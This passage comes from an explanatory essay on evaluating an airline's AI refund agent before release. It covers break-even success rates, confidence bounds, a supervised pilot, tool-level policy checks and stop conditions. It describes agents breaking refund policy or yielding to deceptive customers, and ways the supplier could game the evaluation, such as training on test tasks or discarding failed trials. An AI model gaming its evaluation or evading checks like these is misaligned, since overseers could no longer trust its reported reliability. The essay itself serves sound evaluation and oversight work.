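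The gains from nine successes cover the loss from one failure, so the airline breaks even at a 90% success rate. At 94% it gains $2 per conversation, or $400 a day. If sorting out a failure cost $100 instead of $50, L would be $95 and the break-even rate would be 95%. A manager who doesn't know L to within a factor of two therefore doesn't know whether to require 90% or 95%.

### What the formula leaves out

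The $50 includes only costs that appear in the airline's accounts. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a customer a $300 refund and she accepts the refusal. The airline has kept $300 that belongs to her, so its accounts show this failure as a gain. If one failure in five is like this, counting the customers' losses adds $60 to the average cost of a failure. L becomes $105 and the break-even rate rises to 95.5%.

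The formula also assumes that clerks never make mistakes. If clerks get only 97% of these conversations right, and their mistakes also cost $50, the agent breaks even at 87%. This lower threshold could reverse the decision, but the airline has never measured its clerks' accuracy. The manager keeps 90% as a provisional minimum, knowing that ignoring clerks' mistakes makes it too high, while the other omission makes it too low.

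Legal duties don't fit into L. They work better as limits that the agent has to meet no matter how much money it saves. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's competition authority, a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplies the agent. Authorities can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. If the airline multiplied that fine by a small probability and added it to L, it would be treating its customers' rights as something it may ignore whenever that is cheap.

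### Tasks in proportion to real requests

The manager draws 200 requests at random from last year's refund conversations, and staff turn each one into a task with an answer key. In 160 of them the agent should pay a refund or change a booking, and in 40 it should refuse. The key for a refusal includes the correct reason, so an agent that does nothing fails. Each task runs five times, with these invented results:

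| Type of task | Share of real requests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent should act | 80% | 93% |
| Agent should refuse | 20% | 98% |
| All tasks, weighted by traffic | 100% | 94% |

The weighted pass rate is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 98% = 94%. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions against a policy, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench require a refusal and 26 require an action. With that mix, the same agent would score 95.4%, because refusals are its easier task, while an agent that gives in to pushy customers would score too low.

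A random sample has the right weights automatically. If the manager had ordered 100 tasks of each type to learn more about refusals, weighting the results 80% and 20% would still give an unbiased pass rate. But the standard error would rise from about 1.4 points to 1.7, because the type that makes up most of the traffic would have fewer tasks. The weights also go out of date. After a snowstorm, nearly everyone who calls may be entitled to a refund, and many will have connecting flights, which few of last year's callers had.

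But a random sample is a poor way to find faults. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing a small set of tasks for testing agents, and finds that the selections that estimate the success rate well generally differ from those that find failures early. The manager therefore needs random tasks to estimate the pass rate and a separate set of awkward cases, such as a ticket bought with two gift cards and half used, to help the developers find faults. Counting the awkward cases in the pass rate without reweighting would make it too low.

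### From 94% to 88.7%

The tasks' results have an intraclass correlation of 0.6, so the variance formula for repeated trials gives a standard error of 1.38 points. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is

94% − 1.645 × 1.38 points ≈ 91.7%

Treating all 1,000 trials as independent would give 92.8%. Either figure is above 90%, and a manager who stopped here would release the agent.

But the customers in these trials were simulated, so the manager subtracts three percentage points to allow for differences with real customers. This lowers the bound to 88.7%, and the agent fails the requirement for unattended use. It would have passed with an allowance below 1.7 points, so the decision depends on the manager's guess.

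No published study establishes what the number should be for this airline. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the agent did up to 14 points worse with people than with a simulator. There is also evidence from software development that an automatic score can be much too generous. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI agents and decide whether they would accept each one into their project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. On average, their approval rate was about 24 points below the score from the benchmark's automatic tests.

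METR adjusted that figure for inconsistent reviewers. It also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so 34% approval counts as 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked, but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A refund has no equivalent of coding style, so the airline shouldn't use the 24-point gap unadjusted. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would have revised the work after feedback, and METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Still, the gap arose because the maintainers cared about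 things the tests didn't check. The airline's grader also doesn't check some things customers care about, such as whether the agent explained a deduction clearly or asked before cancelling.

### Is the lower bound too cautious?

The manager's best guess is 91% (94% minus three points), not 88.7%. At 91%, the airline would gain $0.50 per conversation. Someone who cared only about the average financial result would release the agent, because uncertainty above and below the guess cancels out in an average.

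Statisticians have made a similar objection to cautious bounds in general. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on events not yet observed, warns that 95% bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than a 5% chance of error suggests. The manager has combined a bound with an allowance, so the true chance that the agent is below 88.7% may be well under 5%.

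The table shows what follows from three different allowances.

| Allowance for real customers | Best guess | Lower bound | Daily result at the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 91.7% | +$400 |
| 3 points | 91% | 88.7% | +$100 |
| 14 points | 80% | 77.7% | −$1,000 |

If the gap is three points, waiting costs the airline $100 a day. If it is as large as in the Carnegie Mellon study, releasing the agent costs $1,000 a day, and customers lose money too. The manager can run a pilot to measure the gap, which would take a few weeks. The objection would be strong if the manager had to choose now between full release and no release.

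### Measuring the allowance in a pilot

In the pilot, the agent takes a random quarter of refund conversations, about 50 a day. The assignment has to be random because the measured success rate will be too high if clerks give the agent the requests that look easy, or if only customers who like chatbots take part.

In the pilot, a clerk checks what the agent proposes before any money moves. A conversation counts as a success only if the agent's original proposal was correct and the agent told the customer nothing false. If the clerk had to correct the proposal, the conversation counts as a failure even though the customer gets the right refund, because the manager wants to know how the agent would do alone.

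Clerks can disagree as much as METR's maintainers did, so the airline adds some refunds handled by other clerks to the review and hides who handled each one. This also provides the missing figure for the clerks' own success rate. A second person rechecks a sample of refusals, because customers who get too little may never complain.

If the agent's true success rate with customers is 92%, a pilot of about 1,300 conversations has an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 90%. The pilot would take 26 days. If it measures 92%, the lower bound is 90.8%. The manager can compare that bound directly with the requirement, without subtracting an allowance, because the result came from real customers.

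The airline can still use the allowance for later versions of the agent, which it will test in simulation first. Based on the pilot, the allowance is 94 − 92 = 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points because both scores are uncertain. The gap may change if the agent, the simulated customer or the mix of requests changes a lot.

### A separate limit for severe violations

The $50 cost of an average failure doesn't include rare, expensive failures. The airline defines a severe violation as a refund that pays somebody at least $500 more than the rules allow, or that goes to the wrong person, and puts the average cost at $2,000. An agent that succeeds 94% of the time gains $2 per conversation, so one severe violation in 1,000 conversations would cancel the gain.

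*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, contains the same calculation for several kinds of harm. A robot in its example earns $3.49 per delivery. If spoiled food were the only cost, the robot would break even at a spoilage rate of 9.8%. For collisions with pedestrians, the break-even rate is 3.7% if injuries are minor, 0.52% if they are moderate and 0.12% if they are serious.

As the last figure also shows, a break-even rate can't be the whole rule. No city should accept a robot that seriously injures someone on one delivery in 800 just because the business still covers its costs. The limit for severe harm must be at or below the break-even rate, and how far below depends on who gets hurt. If the refund agent pays the wrong person, a passenger may find at the airport that her ticket no longer exists. The manager therefore sets the limit at one in 1,000 for the airline's own losses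 and requires that the agent have no known way to pay the wrong person.

The agent committed no severe violations in the 200 tasks. The upper 95% limit on their rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%, by the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). At that rate, the agent would commit three severe violations a day, at a cost of $6,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean record should change anyone's mind. The method compares the chance of that record for a worse agent and for a better one. If the worse agent commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks and the better one in 0.5%, the ratio for 200 clean tasks is

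(0.99 / 0.995)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The clean record is then almost three times as likely from the better agent, which is useful evidence. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, which are the ones that matter to this airline, it is only about 1.1 times as likely, so the record hardly distinguishes the two agents.

Kaur points out that a test can be more informative without being longer if bad agents fail it much more often than good ones. Suppose an unreliable agent gives in to one in five customers who lie about a death in the family, and a reliable agent gives in to one in 100. The reliable agent is about eight times as likely to get through ten different scenarios of this kind without a violation. Such tests take little effort and are worth running, but they only show how the agent behaves under pressure and don't measure how often customers will apply it.

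### More tests or a check in the refund tool

To support a limit of one in 1,000 by testing alone, the airline would need about 3,000 different tasks without a severe violation. At $50 each, the 2,800 new tasks would cost $140,000. The airline could instead change the refund tool so that it rejects any payment that exceeds the amount due under the fare rules or goes to an account other than the one originally charged.

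Putting the rule into the agent's instructions is much weaker. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding the policy to the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of 300 risky cases. Testing whether the agent knows the rules doesn't help much either. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), a benchmark for sales agents, agents complied almost perfectly when answering static questions but had low rates of safe action even when they knew the relevant rule.

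*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. The program compares each proposed call with rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and with a fresh copy of the database. A customer's claim that someone has approved a payment doesn't count as evidence. On the airline, shop and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database when run without the check, and none with it. Their success rate was 72.7% without the check. It was 70.9% when the program told the agent which rule it had broken, a difference small enough to be chance, and 68.9% when the program only refused the call, a statistically significant drop.

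Checks can even raise the pass rate, because a blocked agent gets a chance to correct itself. When Palumbo and colleagues tested three stronger models on the airline tasks, coded rules on average raised the pass rate from 74.7% to 81.5% and pass^4 from 58.0% to 67.3%, while model fees rose by less than 4%. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse with the rules.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that a check on the airline tasks raised one agent's pass rate from 39% to 54% and made no difference to another that rarely broke the rules. On a different benchmark, where the right moment to act depended on recognising a cue in free text, enforcing the checker's judgement made an agent perform worse than leaving it alone. The refund tool should therefore enforce only rules that it can decide from database fields such as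 price paid, fare class and time of purchase. It can't decide whether a customer's relative has died, so bereavement requests go to a clerk.

The Lean proofs cover the checking program but not the translation of the airline's policy into rules. If a programmer leaves out an exception for cancelled flights, the tool will consistently refuse refunds that the law requires. *NOMOS* (2026), another system for turning written policies into checks, replays each new check over recorded behaviour before the check is used. The airline can do the same with last year's refunds, and a clerk can look at every legitimate payment that the tool would have blocked.

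No tool check covers what the agent says. The agent may promise a refund that the tool then blocks, and the airline may have to honour the promise, as Air Canada did. The manager needs conversation tests and clerks for that risk. For the payments themselves, the check is clearly the better investment, and the manager can focus testing on whether the check works.

### When a threshold becomes a target

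Suppose the airline puts the requirement in its contract and pays the supplier once the agent's lower bound reaches 90%. The supplier now has a reason to raise the score by any means. It could train the model on the 200 tasks, choose an agreeable simulated customer, or exclude failed trials by classifying them as technical faults. It could also report the hardest tasks as ambiguous, which is difficult to police because audits of public benchmarks show that many hard tasks really are faulty.

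Public benchmarks become less useful in a similar way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had abandoned the coding benchmark that METR used. Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026) summarises the reasons as contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks before, and faulty tests. One task's tests reject valid solutions that lack a function with a particular name. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also questions whether scores on the benchmark reflect performance on private code.

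It is better for the airline to publish its threshold and hide the test tasks. If the threshold were secret, the supplier wouldn't know what to build, and nobody outside the manager's office could tell whether it had changed after a disappointing result. For each release test, someone outside the development team draws 200 new requests from recent months, and the supplier sees them only after the test. The used tasks then join the collection for routine checks. At $50 per task, a new set costs $10,000, which the airline can afford for a release but not for every change to a prompt.

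New tasks prevent memorising, but the team can still game the result by arguing that a failure costs $30 instead of $50, which would lower the break-even rate to 83%, or that a two-point allowance for real customers is enough. The manager therefore fixes the costs, the allowance, the simulated customer and the rules for discarding a trial before the test begins. Someone who doesn't know which trials passed decides whether a task is faulty. The pilot is the hardest part to game, because real customers bring requests that nobody on the team wrote.

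### The decision

The manager doesn't release the agent for unattended use, because its lower bound of 88.7% is below the required 90%. Instead, the airline adds the checks to the refund tool, repeats the simulated test with them, and starts the 26-day pilot if the results are no worse.

A clerk approves every refund before the tool pays it. Clerks also check every refusal within a day, while the airline can still correct it. This review costs $2 per conversation, which reduces the saving from $5 to $3.

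The airline writes down the conditions for stopping before the pilot starts:

- The agent stops at once if a severe violation gets past the tool check, whether or not the clerk catches it.
- It stops if 17 or more conversations in a batch of 100 fail. An agent with a success rate of 92% would trigger this about once in 400 batches, and one that had fallen to 80% would trigger it in about four batches out of five.
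- If two customers get the same wrong information about their rights, clerks take over that type of request until the airline has corrected the agent and contacted everyone affected.

Any clerk on duty can stop the agent. Its requests then go back to the clerks, who handle three quarters of all requests even when the agent is running. Pan and colleagues, in their work on reliability engineering, recommend responses that grow with the severity of the risk, from extra logging to a complete shutdown. The CMA tells businesses to act quickly when an agent's mistakes may break consumer law, especially if the agent deals with many people.

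If the pilot's lower bound is above the requirement, the agent may pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. Clerks continue to approve larger refunds and read a random sample of the smaller ones. If the bound is below the requirement, clerks keep approving the agent's refunds, and the manager works out whether the $3 saving justifies keeping the agent.

The permission covers one combination of model, prompt, tools and policy document, and a change to any of them requires a new test. For a reworded prompt, the airline first runs the old and new versions on the collection of used tasks, which costs about $500 in model fees per version for 1,000 trials. It then tests the new version on 200 fresh tasks before release. When the airline changes a refund rule, staff also have to correct the answer keys and the tool check, or the agent will score well for following the old rule. A new model also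 needs another pilot, because it may perform better with the simulated customer but worse with real ones. If the supplier withdraws the tested model before its replacement has passed, clerks go back to handling every refund.
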